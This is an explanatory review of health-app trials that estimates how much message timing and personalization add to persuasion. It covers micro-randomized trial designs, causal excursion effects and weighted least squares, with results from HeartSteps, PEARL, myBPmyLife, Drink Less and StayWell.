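# How Much Timing and Personalization Add to AI Persuasion: Evidence from Adaptive Intervention Trials

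## What does it mean for timing or personalization to add to persuasion?

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, without force or payment. Many warnings about artificial intelligence rest on the assumption that a system that can tailor its messages to a person and choose when to send them will persuade far better than one that sends everyone the same thing. Health researchers have spent about ten years testing that assumption on more ordinary problems, such as getting people to walk more, take their pills or stop smoking.

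Suppose three programs send the same phone reminder, "Time for a five-minute walk." The noon program sends it to every user at noon each day, and the random-hour program sends it once a day at a random hour. The sensor program waits until the phone detects that its owner has been sitting for most of an hour and has nothing in the calendar. The sensor program seems obviously better, since noon will catch some people in meetings and a random hour will catch some of them driving. Measuring how much better it is requires separating the effect of the reminder itself from what the choice of moment adds, two things people often confuse.

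### Timing, personalization and manipulation

A program can use timing, personalization, or both. Timing here means choosing when to deliver a message based on the person's current state or situation. The noon program doesn't use timing in this sense, because its schedule doesn't depend on anything about the user. Personalization means choosing a message's content based on information about the person who will receive it. For example, a program might suggest that a parent walk to the school gate and that a dog owner take a longer route around the park.

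Timing and personalization overlap somewhat in real programs, because the same facts about the moment can shape both what a program sends and whether it sends anything. HeartSteps, a walking program for sedentary adults, tailored the wording of its suggestions to the user's location, the weather, the time of day and the day of the week, as Qian, Walton and colleagues describe in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. It also held suggestions back when the phone's sensors indicated that the user might be driving.

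Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving reasons they can inspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats manipulation and persuasion as overlapping but not equivalent, and puts the same emphasis on exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

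Neither timing nor personalization is manipulative in itself. A walking reminder that arrives when the user has fifteen free minutes gives him a reason he can evaluate and time to act on it. A betting company could use much the same data to send an offer late at night after a run of losses. Henry, Blay-Tofey and colleagues use the phrase "states of vulnerability and opportunity" in *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* for times when a person is susceptible to change for the worse or for the better. A clinic and a betting company both want to find the vulnerable moments, the clinic to send help and the company to encourage more betting.

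### The parts of an adaptive program

Health researchers call something like the sensor program a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), meaning a program that uses current data about a person to decide when to send support and what to send. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, the paper that later work usually relies on for the design, defines its components, and the standard list now has six. In *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, Hsu, Whelan and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with a very similar program that prompts people who have been sedentary for 50 minutes, unless they are busy or in a moving vehicle.

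The first part is the decision point, a moment when the system may either send a message or not. For the walking reminder, this could be every minute of the waking day. The HeartSteps team first planned it that way, then settled on five decision points a day, at times each user chose. In earlier data on employed people, step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and the hours after dinner, so messages at those times had the most room to change how much people walked.

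At each decision point, the program checks its tailoring variables, the information on which the choice depends. In the sensor program, these are the minutes of sitting, the vehicle check and the calendar. The program then picks from its intervention options. The sensor program has only two, sending the reminder and doing nothing, though a designer could add a gentler prompt to stand up and stretch. Doing nothing is a useful option because reminders can have lasting drawbacks. Qian and colleagues point out that interruptions irritate people, sometimes enough to make them give up on a program, and that repeated notifications lead to habituation, in which users respond less and may eventually stop noticing. A reminder at a bad moment can therefore fail to prompt a walk and may also make the next reminder less effective.

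A decision rule specifies which option to use based on the variables. For example, the rule might be to send a message only if the user has been sitting for 50 minutes, is not in a vehicle and has an empty calendar. A researcher can write such a rule by hand, or an algorithm can learn one from the results of earlier messages.

The remaining parts are the proximal and distal outcomes. The proximal outcome is what researchers measure soon after a decision point. HeartSteps used the number of steps in the following 30 minutes because five or even fifteen minutes might not leave time to act on a suggestion, while ordinary movement over a full hour could obscure a two-minute stretch. The distal outcome is the lasting result the program is meant to produce, such as lower blood pressure after six months.

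Improving the proximal outcome may not improve the distal one. Someone who takes a walk at two o'clock because his phone buzzed may skip the walk he would have taken at six, which raises his half-hour step count but not his total for the day. Or the extra steps may add to the day's total but be too few to affect his heart. Qian and colleagues treat the link between the two outcomes as a hypothesis that designers must state explicitly and that may be wrong.

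The same six parts apply to programs very different from a step counter. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a smoking-cessation program with a decision point every two waking hours and the smoker's self-reported stress as a tailoring variable. Its options are a low-effort coping strategy, a more demanding one, and no prompt. The proximal outcome is whether the person engaged with such strategies in the past hour, and the distal outcome is seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12.

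Researchers use the term "just-in-time adaptive intervention" (JITAI) inconsistently. Hsu and colleagues found 62 studies that met their criteria for a JITAI, but only 18 used the name. Some researchers reserve the term for sensor-triggered programs, others for programs in which an algorithm sets the timing.

### Four conditions, and which of them to compare

If a trial reports that the sensor program works, the meaning of that result depends on what the program was compared with. Four conditions are common in this research: no message, messages at random, messages by a fixed rule, and messages chosen by an adaptive program. Most trials include two or three of them. PEARL, a Google trial of walking prompts, had all four, which makes it a convenient template.

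In PEARL, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomized 13,463 Fitbit users for 60 days. One group got no prompts. Everyone else got one prompt a day from a shared library of about 155, which covered six themes (planning and social opportunity, for instance) and went out in the morning or the afternoon. That made twelve combinations of theme and time, and the groups differed only in how the program picked among them:

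- For the random group, it drew the theme and the time by lot each day.
- For the fixed group, it used answers to a survey at the start. Themes on which a person reported more of a barrier to exercise came up more often, and someone who preferred mornings had a 70% chance of a morning prompt. The rule never changed afterwards.
- For the adaptive group, a contextual bandit made the choice. This is a learning algorithm that picks among options using current information, here including recent step counts and the day of the week, and updates from the observed result.

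The arithmetic behind the comparisons is short. Write Y for a group's average daily steps. Then

Y(adaptive) − Y(none) = [Y(random) − Y(none)] + [Y(adaptive) − Y(random)]

The first bracket is the message effect, the difference between receiving untargeted messages and receiving none. The second bracket is the gain from adaptation, or how much choosing for the person or the moment adds over sending the same number of messages at random. Replacing random selection with a fixed rule in this comparison gives the gain over a fixed rule. A trial that compares an adaptive program only with no messages measures the sum of the message effect and the gain from adaptation, and statistical analysis can't separate them afterwards.

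A hypothetical trial of the walking reminder shows how misleading the sum can be. The trial has four large groups of office workers. One group gets no reminders, and each of the other three gets exactly one a day.

| Condition | Average steps a day (imaginary) | Difference from no message |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 5,000 | – |
| Random hour | 5,380 | +380 |
| Noon for everyone | 5,370 | +370 |
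| Sensor program | 5,400 | +400 |

The sensor program adds 400 steps a day compared with sending no reminders, but sending reminders at a random hour adds 380, and sending them at noon adds 370. The sensors, calendar access and decision rule together therefore add only 20 steps over a random hour and 30 over noon. Most of the gain for these office workers comes from getting a reminder at all, so reporting only the 400-step figure would be accurate but would lead most readers to credit the timing.

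That reading depends on both programs sending the same number of reminders. If each reminder instead added 100 steps whenever it arrived, and the sensor program sent three a day while the random program sent one, the sensor program would win by 200 steps a day with no skill in choosing moments. Real trials have this problem. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same trial, tabulates earlier studies, including one with 27 diabetes patients that compared a fixed weekly reminder with personalized feedback that could come daily. A difference between those groups could come from the personalization or from the extra messages. Unequal message counts can also hide a benefit. If an adaptive program gets the same steps from half the messages, it interrupts its users half as often, but a comparison of step counts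 alone would show no advantage.

Counting the messages sent is also not quite enough, because people don't see all of them. In the HeartSteps pilot, users missed about one suggestion a day because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket. A program that waits until the phone is in its owner's hand could beat a random schedule because people read more of its messages. That gain would be due to timing, but it would come from exposure (whether, and how often, a message reaches the person) rather than from reaching people when they are easier to persuade.

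What a comparison measures also depends on what the fixed rule contains. The noon reminder uses no personal information. PEARL's fixed rule used a questionnaire, so comparing its adaptive and fixed groups measures what continual updating adds to one-off personalization, while comparing its fixed and random groups tests the one-off personalization itself. Because PEARL's algorithm chose both theme and time, its advantage over the random group is the combined effect of timing and personalization. Separating them would require another group in which the algorithm chose only the time.

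Comparing messages with no messages also has weaknesses. PEARL's no-message group still received the Fitbit app's ordinary notifications, including automated reminders to be active, so "no message" meant no extra message. People in that group could also notice that they weren't getting daily prompts, whereas people in the random and adaptive groups all saw a prompt every day and had much less information for guessing which group they were in.

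Many trials nevertheless compare a program only with no messages. Examples in the preprint's table are REINFORCE, which tested text messages for people with diabetes who were taking medication, and VALENTINE, which tested activity prompts for heart patients in rehabilitation. Such trials can show whether a program is worth having, but not whether the adaptive part of it was worth building.

### Putting effects on one scale

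Effects measured in steps, pills and points on an opinion scale cannot be compared directly, so researchers often report a standardized effect. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, which measures how widely people differ. Researchers write the standardized effect as *d*, or as *g* when it includes a small correction for sample size.

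People in PEARL's main analysis averaged 5,618 steps a day before the trial, with an SD of about 1,500, so an effect of 0.1 SD is about 150 steps, or roughly a minute and a half of walking. If one group gained 0.1 SD and another gained nothing, a random person from the first group would have walked more than a random person from the second about 53% of the time, assuming normal distributions, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At 0.5 SD, or 750 steps, the figure is 64%. The imaginary sensor program has an effect of 0.27 SD compared with sending no messages, and 0.01 SD compared with sending them at a random hour.

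Comparing two such numbers requires knowing which SD each was divided by. In PEARL, the SD had grown to about 2,070 steps by the second month, probably in part because the trial admitted only people who walked less than 8,000 steps a day, which narrowed the spread at baseline. The same 150 steps are 0.10 of the baseline SD but 0.07 of the second-month SD. Steps in the next half hour have yet another SD, so an effect of 0.1 SD on a proximal outcome like this can be a very different amount of walking from 0.1 SD on a six-month outcome.

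### Why health trials are a good place to look

The typical persuasion experiment shows each person one message and asks for an opinion straight afterwards, so timing plays almost no part. Health trials send messages for weeks or months, track people's circumstances with sensors, and measure what people do rather than what they intend. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a successor to HeartSteps in which participants wear a Fitbit for at least ten hours a day for a year. The program repeatedly randomizes whether each person gets a walking suggestion, so the same people contribute moments with and without a message.

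Not all of the field is that good. Hsu and colleagues found that 55% of the programs they reviewed relied only on users' self-reports for tailoring. They also found that 71% of the studies were designed to test whether a program was feasible, acceptable or usable, and only about a quarter to test whether it changed behaviour.

The participants were also people who wanted to change. PEARL's volunteers signed up through a recruitment card on the page where they check their steps, took part without pay and could switch the notifications off. HeartSteps users could mute its suggestions for up to eight hours. Participants in both trials had asked for the reminders, so how far their results carry over to unrequested persuasion is a separate question.

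## How does a trial measure the effect of one message at one moment?

PEARL assigned each person to a group once and kept them there for 60 days. A trial like that can show that one way of sending prompts works better than another, but it provides little evidence on whether a reminder at two o'clock does more than the same reminder at seven. To test that, researchers use a micro-randomized trial (MRT), which randomizes each participant again at every decision point, meaning each time the program could send a message. This continues for weeks, so each participant is randomized hundreds of times.

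### Inside a single decision point

HeartSteps ran for 42 days with five decision points a day, which makes 210 for each of its 37 participants. Qian and colleagues describe what happened at each one:

1. The phone checked whether its owner was available. If she seemed to be driving, had muted the suggestions or had been walking within the past 90 seconds, it did nothing.
2. If she was available, the software drew lots. She had a 0.3 chance of a suggestion to walk for a few minutes, a 0.3 chance of a suggestion to get up and move briefly, and a 0.4 chance of nothing.
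3. A wristband counted her steps over the next 30 minutes.

The analysis excludes moments when a participant is unavailable, so the trial can't measure a message's effect at those moments. HeartSteps couldn't distinguish drivers from bus passengers and treated both as unavailable, so its data can't show whether bus passengers would have used a suggestion.

The randomization probability depends mostly on how many interruptions people will put up with. In *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015) planned HeartSteps with a 0.4 chance of a suggestion, or about two a day. The team later raised it to 0.6 to make up for suggestions that people missed. The probability has to stay above zero and below one at any moment when researchers want to measure a message's effect, because if a program always sends a message at lunch, there are no lunches without one to compare.

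The probability of sending a message can also vary with the person's situation, which helps when the situation of interest is rare. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) uses observational data for planning, in which people averaged 2.8 stressed episodes and 17.1 unstressed episodes a day. If the probability were the same for both, most messages would be sent during unstressed episodes, so a stratified trial uses a higher probability for stressed ones.

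A trial can compare messages with each other without including a no-message option. The protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* randomly selects one of three reminders at each mealtime: one about losing an incentive, one about the person's recent logging and a neutral one. The outcome is whether the person logs a meal within two hours. Because every option is a reminder, the trial can measure the effect of the wording but not the effect of sending a reminder at all.

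Repeated randomization gives two kinds of comparison. At any one decision point, some people get a message and others don't, as in an ordinary trial. Each person also has half hours with a message and half hours without, so researchers can compare a postman's steps with his own instead of a programmer's. Using both comparisons reduces the number of people needed. Liao and colleagues calculated that a 42-day trial with five decision points a day and 70% availability needs 32 people to detect an average effect of 0.10 SD with 80% power, and 112 people for 0.05 SD. They assumed that the effect starts at zero and changes smoothly, peaking on day 29. By the standard formula, an ordinary two-group trial that measured one half hour per person would need about 3,100 people to detect 0.10 SD.

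### The effect of departing from the schedule once

By the twentieth day, every participant has a different history of messages, and that history may affect how she responds to the next one. MRT researchers estimate the causal excursion effect, which averages over those histories.

Write Yₜ₊₁ for the steps after decision point t, and Aₜ for the draw, with 1 for a message and 0 for none. Iₜ is 1 if the person is available. Sₜ is a possible moderator, meaning a characteristic of the person or moment with which the size of the effect may vary, such as the time of day. Āₜ₋₁ is the whole sequence of earlier draws. At each moment a person has two potential outcomes, the steps she would take with a message and the steps she would take without one, and only one of them ever happens. The causal excursion effect is the expected difference between them:

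β(t, s) = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ]

The effect at decision point t is the expected difference in the next outcome between sending a message and not sending one, among people who are available and whose moderator S has the value s. It is averaged over the messages they got earlier and everything else that S leaves out. With no moderator, it is the average effect among everyone available at that point. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes, but because the program randomly decides whether to send a message, moments with and without one are alike on average in every other respect.

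An "excursion" is a departure from the trial's own schedule. The person follows that schedule up to decision point t, then either gets the message or doesn't. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule of one message every other day with a schedule of four a day. People who get four a day may be so tired of the messages that one more does nothing, while people who get fewer still respond. Two trials of the same message can therefore produce different estimates that are both correct. For this reason, Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016) advise reporting the treatment probabilities alongside any estimate in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*.

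This dependence is useful for improving a program. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) points out that a positive effect in a given context indicates that sending messages more often in that context than the trial did would improve the next outcome. But the dependence makes it harder to learn how persuasive a message is in general.

A person who isn't sent a message at one moment may still get one before the outcome period ends. If the outcome covers the next hour and the program can still send something twenty minutes later, the trial compares a message now with a mixture of a later message and none.

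### An invented trial with forty people

Suppose 40 office workers try the five-minute walking reminder for six weeks, with five decision points a day, for a total of 8,400 decision points. People are available at 80% of them, or 6,720, and the program sends a reminder at exactly half of those. The outcome is the number of steps a person takes in the 30 minutes after each decision point.

| Time of day | Available moments | Mean steps with reminder | Mean steps without | Difference |
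|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime (three points) | 4,032 | 240 | 200 | +40 |
| Evening (two points) | 2,688 | 310 | 300 | +10 |
| All | 6,720 | 268 | 240 | +28 |

The average causal excursion effect is 268 − 240 = 28 steps. Subtracting the raw means is enough when the chance of a reminder is the same at every available moment.

The standard error of that figure is about 7 steps if the outcome has an SD of 280 steps and everyone responds equally. People probably don't respond equally, and if the true effect varies between them with an SD of 30 steps, the standard error rises to 8.3 and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 45 steps. Extending the trial to twelve weeks would lower the standard error to 6.8, while doubling the number of people would lower it to 5.9, because more data from the same 40 people can't show how other people respond.

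The moderated effect is β₀ + β₁S, where S is 1 in the evening and 0 in the daytime. The daytime effect, β₀, is 40, and the change from daytime to evening, β₁, is −30.

Researchers can use an MRT to estimate how much timing adds. The invented program sends two reminders a day, spread at random over the available moments, and each adds 28 steps on average. If it sent both only in the daytime, and people responded to the new schedule as they did to the old one, each would add 40 steps, a gain of 12 from adaptation. If a trial found the same effect at every hour, that would imply no gain from choosing the hour, however large the effect was.

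### Weighted and centered least squares

Comparing raw means no longer measures a message's effect once the chance of a message varies. Suppose the designers had expected evenings to work best and had set the probability at 0.75 in the evening and 0.25 in the daytime. The same people, responding in the same way, would have 1,008 daytime moments with a reminder and 3,024 without, and 2,016 evening moments with a reminder and 672 without. The mean would be 286.7 steps with a reminder and 218.2 without. The difference of 68.5 steps is well above the reminder's effect at any time of day, because these people walk more in the evening anyway and most of the reminders would go out then.

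Boruvka and colleagues developed the standard remedy, weighted and centered least squares (WCLS). It chooses the values of α and β that minimize this sum over all people and decision points:

Σ Iₜ Wₜ [ Yₜ₊₁ − Zₜ′α − (Aₜ − p̃ₜ) Sₜ′β ]²

Zₜ′α is a working model of the person's average step count, built from things known beforehand, such as her steps in the previous half hour. Sₜ′β is the effect of the message, and S includes a constant, so β covers both β₀ and β₁. Iₜ removes the moments when the person was unavailable. pₜ is the actual probability of a message, and p̃ₜ is a reference probability that the analyst picks and that may depend only on the moderators in S. The weight Wₜ is p̃ₜ/pₜ if the program sent a message and (1 − p̃ₜ)/(1 − pₜ) if it didn't.

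The weights make the data look as if the program had used the reference probability throughout. With a reference of 0.5, each daytime reminder in the lopsided trial counts as 0.5/0.25 = 2 reminders, and each evening reminder counts as two-thirds of one. The 1,008 daytime reminders then count as 2,016 and the 2,016 evening reminders as 1,344, the same numbers as in the even trial. Weighting the moments without a reminder also makes their counts match the even trial, and the estimate returns to 28.

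Centering means subtracting the reference probability from the draw, so that a message counts as +0.5 and no message as −0.5. After weighting, the centered draw averages zero whatever happened earlier, so it is unrelated to the working model's errors. The estimate of β therefore approaches the true value as the data grow, even if the model of ordinary walking is poor, as long as the form chosen for the effect is right. This matters because nobody can write down a correct model of someone's next half hour of walking from 200 earlier half hours. A good working model still makes the estimate more precise. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, including the previous half hour's steps cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.074 to 0.067, about as much as 20% more data would.

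Ordinary regression lacks this protection. Boruvka and colleagues simulated trials with a true average effect of −0.20, in which the chance of treatment depended on a moderator and on the previous treatment assignment. The WCLS estimates averaged −0.20. Estimates from an ordinary regression that controlled for the moderator but assumed the same treatment effect in every context averaged −0.17 when the moderator changed the effect a little and −0.10 when it changed the effect a lot. This kind of regression gives extra weight to contexts in which the chance of treatment was closest to 50%, and in the simulation the treatment worked less well in those contexts.

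A subtler problem can arise when earlier messages affect the moderators or control variables, even if the chance of a message is always 50%. Suppose the analysis controls for how much the person walked after the previous decision point. Because measurements from one person resemble each other, many analysts would use a mixed model, which gives each person her own baseline, or a regression that assumes correlated errors. Both methods use the unexplained part of one outcome to adjust the others. But if she walked unusually far at two o'clock, the surplus is in both the unexplained part of that outcome and the control variable for the next decision point. The methods multiply these two quantities, and because they are correlated, their products don't average to zero, which biases the estimate. In another simulation by Boruvka and colleagues, the estimated effect was −0.13 when the true effect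 was −0.20, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 66% of the time.

WCLS avoids the problem by fitting the model as if the moments were independent, then computing standard errors with a formula that allows for correlation among each person's measurements. Standard software can do this, with a correction for trials of fewer than about 50 people. The method also works for more than two options, and *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) uses that version.

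### Standardizing an effect that changes

Liao and colleagues define the standardized effect at decision point t as

d(t) = β(t) / σ̄

where σ̄² is the variance of the outcome among available people with the same draw, averaged over all the decision points. For the invented trial, d is 28/280 = 0.10 overall, 0.14 in the daytime and 0.04 in the evening. The denominator is the spread of half-hour step counts, which are very erratic, so 0.10 is a small number of steps in absolute terms but a noticeable share (12%) of what these people would otherwise have walked in that half hour.

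Since σ̄ is a single number for the whole study, d(t) changes only when the effect does. It may rise at first as people learn what the suggestions involve, then fall as they start ignoring them, and in HeartSteps it did fall. It can also change because different people are available. Liao and colleagues describe participants who form a walking habit, and so are already walking at the decision point, and others who lose interest and keep switching the messages off. Both groups drop out of the later estimates, and the effect among those who remain could be larger or smaller.

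The average effect measured in a trial therefore depends on the trial's length. If the invented reminder adds 56 steps on the first day of a six-week trial and its effect falls in a straight line to zero on the last, the average is 28 steps, or 0.10 SD. A team that stopped after two weeks would have reported 0.17 SD for the same reminder and the same people.

### Trials that randomize less often

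Some decisions come up every few weeks, such as whether to give a struggling participant a human coach. A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) suits these decisions because it re-randomizes people at a few stages according to how they have responded. Imagine 200 sedentary people, of whom 100 start with phone reminders and 100 with a printed plan. After a month, 40 of those with reminders are walking enough and continue as before. The trial randomizes the other 60 again, so that 30 get a coach and 30 get more frequent reminders. It does the same for people who started with the plan and aren't walking enough. The design thus contains four complete policies, such as "start with reminders, and add a coach if they aren't working".

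To estimate the policy's average result after six months, the researchers combine the 40 responders with the 30 people who got a coach. They count each of those 30 twice because the other half of the non-responders did not get a coach. If the responders average 7,000 steps a day and the coached group averages 5,500, the policy's average is 0.4 × 7,000 + 0.6 × 5,500 = 6,100. A plain average of the 70 people would be 6,357, which is too high.

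An ordinary trial randomizes people once, between complete programs, and suits a choice between rules that already exist. BariFit, a program for people who had had weight-loss surgery, combined this design with an MRT. Qian and colleagues report that the team randomized people once, at the start, between two formulas for setting daily step goals, to learn which led to more walking over 120 days. The team randomized walking suggestions five times a day to learn when to send them. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* uses both designs in turn for a chronic pain app. A four-week trial compares the app with and without its adaptive messages, and a 12-week MRT follows.

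### What an MRT leaves open

The invented trial can't show how many steps a day the whole program adds. Multiplying 28 steps per reminder by two reminders a day gives 56, but that could be too high, because some of those steps may only replace later ones. It could also be too low. If six weeks of reminders build a habit, people will also walk more in the half hours without a reminder, and the measured difference will shrink even though the program is working. Everyone in the trial is on the program, so there is no comparison group that went six weeks without it. Measuring the total effect of a policy, including the daytime-only schedule that looked 12 steps better per reminder, requires a trial that randomly assigns people to that policy or an alternative.

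Researchers can also use the same data to estimate somewhat later effects. Boruvka and colleagues define lagged effects, which compare outcomes several decision points after a message and average over whatever messages came in between. They applied this method to data from 28 students using an app to reduce smoking and heavy drinking, though the app had not randomized its messages. The estimated effect at the second decision point after a mindfulness message ranged from 1.74 fewer cigarettes a day to 0.76 more, too wide a range to show whether the message reduced or increased smoking. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the approach to an outcome that researchers measure once, at the end. Such effects are harder to estimate because 40 people supply 6,720 half hours but only 40 final blood pressure readings, and one reminder among about eighty is unlikely to have changed any of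 those readings much.

Estimating a moderator's influence takes far more data than estimating an average effect. The estimated difference in the message's effect between daytime and evening is 30 steps, which is larger than the average effect of 28 steps. But its standard error is about 14 steps even if everyone responds alike, so its 95% interval runs from 3 to 57 steps. Measuring a 15-step difference with the same relative precision would take about 160 people. For a state that occurs at only one in twenty available moments, the standard error would be about 31 steps, so a trial of this size would usually miss even a 30-step difference.

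## How much does a message change behaviour, and does the moment matter?

In the HeartSteps pilot, a suggestion to move added about 35 steps to an average of 253 over the next half hour (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019, *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*). That is a 14% increase, or some twenty seconds of walking. The p-value was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so there is some evidence that the average suggestion worked, but it isn't strong.

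The effect in HeartSteps depended on the kind of suggestion and on how long people had been in the trial. Suggestions to go for a short walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to get up and move briefly had no clear effect. At the start of the trial, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps, an increase of 66%, but the effect shrank over the following weeks, so results from the first few days alone would have overstated the effect over the whole trial.

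### Six months of walking messages

The myBPmyLife program, for people with high blood pressure, tested similar messages on many more people for much longer. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, analysed 287 participants for up to 173 days each. Four times a day, the program randomly chose between a message about activity (12.5% chance), a message about salt (12.5%) and no message (75%), for a total of 187,517 decision points. It tailored the activity messages to the time of day, the day of the week, the weather and how mobile the person was.

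People took an average of 456 steps in the hour after a decision point. An activity message multiplied the count by 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04), or about 5 extra steps. The top of the interval is about 18 extra steps, or 0.03 SD. This null result is much more informative than one from a small trial because it rules out even a modest average effect on walking in the next hour.

The results of the two trials may be more consistent than the gap between 14% and 1% makes them look. Suppose the myBPmyLife messages had worked exactly as well as those in HeartSteps, adding 35 steps each for six weeks, and had then stopped working. Averaged over 173 days, that would be 8 or 9 steps per message, which is about 2% of the hourly count and well inside the interval. However, Golbus and colleagues also let the effect vary over time and found no significant change, which counts against this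 explanation because a large early effect that later vanished should have been at least partly visible in that analysis.

Another difference is that participants in myBPmyLife already averaged 7,408 steps a day, so many of them had less room to improve. In an exploratory analysis of the less active participants, an activity message raised the hourly step count by 4% (95% interval 0% to 8%).

After six months, the program as a whole had increased walking by 489 steps a day relative to a comparison group that had only a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor, although participants' blood pressure was no lower. The immediate effect of the messages can't explain much of that increase. People got about one activity message every two days, so even at 18 steps each, the messages would have added only about 9 steps a day. Golbus and colleagues suggest that the app's goals and feedback may have caused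 the increase, or that the messages may have worked too slowly for their effect to show up in an hourly step count. No group had the app without the messages, so the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Getting people to open an app

Within an hour, the salt messages in myBPmyLife raised use of the app by 95.5% and searches for low-salt foods by 113%. But the number of lower-salt food choices that people recorded over the next 24 hours didn't rise (estimated ratio 0.93, interval 0.83 to 1.04). People recorded those choices in the same app, so if the messages had only improved their record-keeping, the count should have risen even with no change in diet.

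The team decided on the app-use analysis after the trial. Still, an effect that size is hard to attribute to chance, and a British trial found the same thing with an outcome chosen in advance. In that trial, reported in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomized 349 users of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, at 8 p.m. every day for 30 days. Each time, users had a 30% chance of getting the standard reminder to fill in their drinks diary, a 30% chance of getting one from a bank of 30 new messages, and a 40% chance of getting nothing.

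Users opened the app in the next hour on 3.6% of evenings without a notification and about 13% of evenings with one, a 3.5-fold increase after adjustment (95% interval 2.9 to 4.3). The wording made little difference. New messages written with help from behavioural scientists increased openings 3.4-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for the old standard sentence.

The 3.5-fold increase in the first hour amounts to nine extra openings per hundred notifications. Over the full 24 hours after eight o'clock, users opened the app on 28.0% of days without a notification and 34.7% of days with one, a difference of fewer than seven openings per hundred. A rough estimate from these raw percentages suggests that about a quarter of the extra openings in the first hour would have happened later anyway. The adjusted results show the same pattern, with the 3.5-fold effect falling to 1.26-fold over the full day.

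A program that times its messages for when people are holding their phones can get faster responses. It will then look good on any outcome measured within the hour, even if people end up doing exactly as much as before.

It is less clear what Drink Less users did after opening the app. Half of the sessions in the notification group lasted about 35 seconds or less. People who received notifications used the app for a median of 11 days before going at least a week without it, compared with 7 days for a separate group that got none, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial recruited far fewer people than planned, so it could well have missed a real benefit. Bell and colleagues couldn't measure any effect on drinking, because users often left diary entries blank or filled in several days at once.

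Unsurprisingly, notifications change app use more easily than they change diet or exercise. Opening an app takes one tap when the notification is already on the screen, while going for a walk takes time and preparation. A large effect on app use is therefore little evidence of a large effect on diet or exercise, and vice versa.

### Prompts that involve another person

A trial with couples is the main exception to the small effects on activity found in other trials. Höhener, Tobias and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Smartphone-Based Dyadic Interventions to Increase Physical Activity in Romantic Couples*, recruited 38 Swiss couples who wanted to be more active and followed them for 55 days. The app asked one partner to do something for the other, such as offer encouragement, or asked both to do something together, such as list the advantages of exercise. The couples also had a lesson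 in how to support each other and planned their exercise every Sunday.

A wrist sensor recorded 11.2 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity on days when a prompt targeted a person's own activity. When the prompt targeted their partner's activity, the person helping was active for 7.2 more minutes. These effects are large compared with five extra steps. One plausible reason is that the message reached people through someone they live with, who can suggest a walk, take over the washing-up, or notice when they haven't been active.

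This was a pilot, and its results need confirming in a larger trial. The main analyses used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction. The sensors recorded an average of 117 active minutes a day, although participants had joined because they exercised for less than 150 minutes a week, so the sensors probably counted a good deal of ordinary movement as exercise. The comparison is also harder to interpret than the one in HeartSteps because some prompts targeted a later day on which the couple planned to exercise. The analysis may therefore partly compare exercise days with other days.

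### An afternoon effect that isn't one

The trials so far mostly show whether a message has any effect. To learn whether the moment matters, researchers have to compare the message's effect at different moments, which is easy to confuse with comparing how people are doing at those moments.

StayWell was a 60-day program of supportive text messages that drew on two kinds of psychotherapy and gave advice on things like stress, sleep and enjoyable activities. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 373 adults in the random arm of a three-arm trial. Each day, the program chose one of six types of message or no message, with equal probability, and picked a time between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Three hours after that time, it asked people to rate their mood from 1 to 9.

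The most effective type of message raised the average mood rating by 0.053, with a standard error of 0.054. Ratings had an SD of 1.92, so this is about 0.03 SD, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.08 SD. An effect much larger than 0.08 SD on a typical day is unlikely, at least for the average participant and for mood three hours later.

Figueroa and colleagues found that mood ratings were 0.086 points higher when the program picked the 3 to 6 p.m. window, which meant asking about mood between 6 and 9 p.m. In their results section, they correctly describe this as an effect of the time window itself, not a change in how well the messages worked. It does not support the claim in their abstract that "sending a message in the afternoon was more effective".

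The invented trial of walking reminders could mislead in the same way, because people walked more in the evening with or without a reminder, but a reminder added more steps in the daytime. To find the best time for a StayWell message, researchers need the interaction between message and time, which is how much the message's effect differs between time windows.

Figueroa and colleagues tested those interactions and found some evidence that messages work less well in the afternoon. Messages encouraging enjoyable activities and messages about sleep, food and exercise were significantly less effective between three and six o'clock. One possible reason is that a suggestion to do something is less useful when little of the day is left. Two other types, about building skills and about relationships, had a positive effect in the morning among people in poor or fair health, but worked less well among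 people in good health.

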